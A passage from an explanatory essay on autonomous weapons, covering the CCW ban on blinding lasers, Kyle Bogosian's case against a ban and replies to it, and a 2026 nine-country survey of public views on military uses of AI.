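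The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging example. States agreed on it in 1995, before any army used the weapon widely. However, armies had other ways to do what a blinding laser does, and no enemy was jamming those alternatives. The ban suggests that states can agree to prohibit a weapon they have little need for, but they increasingly need autonomous drones.

### Bogosian's case against a ban

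Kyle Bogosian questioned whether a ban would be desirable. In his 2019 Effective Altruism Forum essay *On AI Weapons*, he concluded that autonomous weapons were more likely to be a good development than a bad one, though he was uncertain and thought neutrality was also defensible. He therefore saw no justification for spending effort to stop them. He advised people who still opposed the weapons to work for an international treaty rather than encourage general hostility towards them in Western countries. He thought the question of who would control such weapons in a power struggle within a country was more important and more neglected.

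The reply from Simmons-Edler and colleagues is about how often wars happen. Total deaths are the number of wars multiplied by the average deaths in each. If autonomous weapons made the average war 30% less deadly, total deaths would still rise if wars became more than about 43% more frequent (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so this disagreement is a matter of judgement. The war in Ukraine is weak evidence either way, because drones have changed how both sides fight but did not cause the invasion.

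Aguirre replies that an average leaves out the worst cases, such as a mass killing by drone swarm, which could outweigh many small improvements.

Bogosian's advice about treaties is harder to dispute. Public pressure in democracies might stop only their own armies from developing the weapons, whereas an agreement that binds rivals would restrain both sides, at least if the rivals keep to it. His concern about control within a country is also a good reason for rules, but those rules need to be in domestic law. The CCW applies to armed conflict, so a new protocol would probably not stop a ruler from using autonomous drones against protesters.

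### What people in nine countries think

Campaigners often say that the public rejects autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied public opinion on them in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online in each, with quotas for age, gender and region. The fieldwork ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so most people answered before the Iran war began on 28 February.

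Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal, and each group included one that supports decisions, one with a human in the loop and one that is fully autonomous. The averages below give each country equal weight.

| Use of AI | Lethal | Role of AI | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
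| Find supply routes in satellite images | No | Supports decisions | 5.27 | Finland, 5.04 | China, 5.50 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | No | Human in the loop | 5.15 | UK, 4.94 | China, 5.47 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Autonomous | 5.10 | UK, 4.71 | China, 5.52 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | Yes | Supports decisions | 5.05 | UK, 4.67 | China, 5.41 |
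| Suggest attack options during combat | Yes | Human in the loop | 4.92 | UK, 4.45 | China, 5.40 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Autonomous | 4.51 | UK, 3.89 | Taiwan, 5.06 |

Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Moving from a human in the loop to full autonomy lowered average support by about 0.06 points for non-lethal uses and 0.42 points for lethal ones. People seem to object much more to combining killing with autonomy than to autonomy itself. But each use was a single example, so details other than lethality and automation may explain some of these differences.

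Respondents did not generally reject even the least popular use. Only the British average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 7, and by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Jungherr and colleagues incorrectly give the midpoint as 3.5.

But on the question of principle, the same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with averages from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. In all nine countries, the average respondent also leaned towards agreeing that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. China's average was 4.98 both for that statement and for the appropriateness of the system that destroys enemy units by itself.

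The wording probably explains much of the contradiction. The example described a defence system that attacks "enemy units" on a battlefield, with no civilians and no mistakes. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. People may also hold a principle but make an exception for defending their own country.

So the claim that autonomous weapons lack public support is true of the general idea but doubtful for a specific defensive weapon. The averages may overstate acceptance, because across the survey people who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5% of participants said they could not judge any of the six. The sample did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

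A favourable view of AI's benefits to society was the best predictor of support for military AI, followed by a greater willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to views on the six uses as a whole, although it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous lethal use. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses, perhaps because they feared that an enemy would get the technology first. If so, warnings about more capable AI could increase public support for building military versions of it.

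The survey's results on targeting software are less useful to campaigners. Using AI to identify targets for air strikes scored 5.05, almost the same as using drones to disrupt communications. The strike on the school in Minab may have changed some minds since then, but finding out would require repeating the survey.

Public opinion does not explain governments' positions in Geneva. British participants were the least favourable to autonomous lethal force, yet their government opposed a binding treaty. China's government said it was open to a new protocol, even though Chinese participants were among the most favourable to such force.
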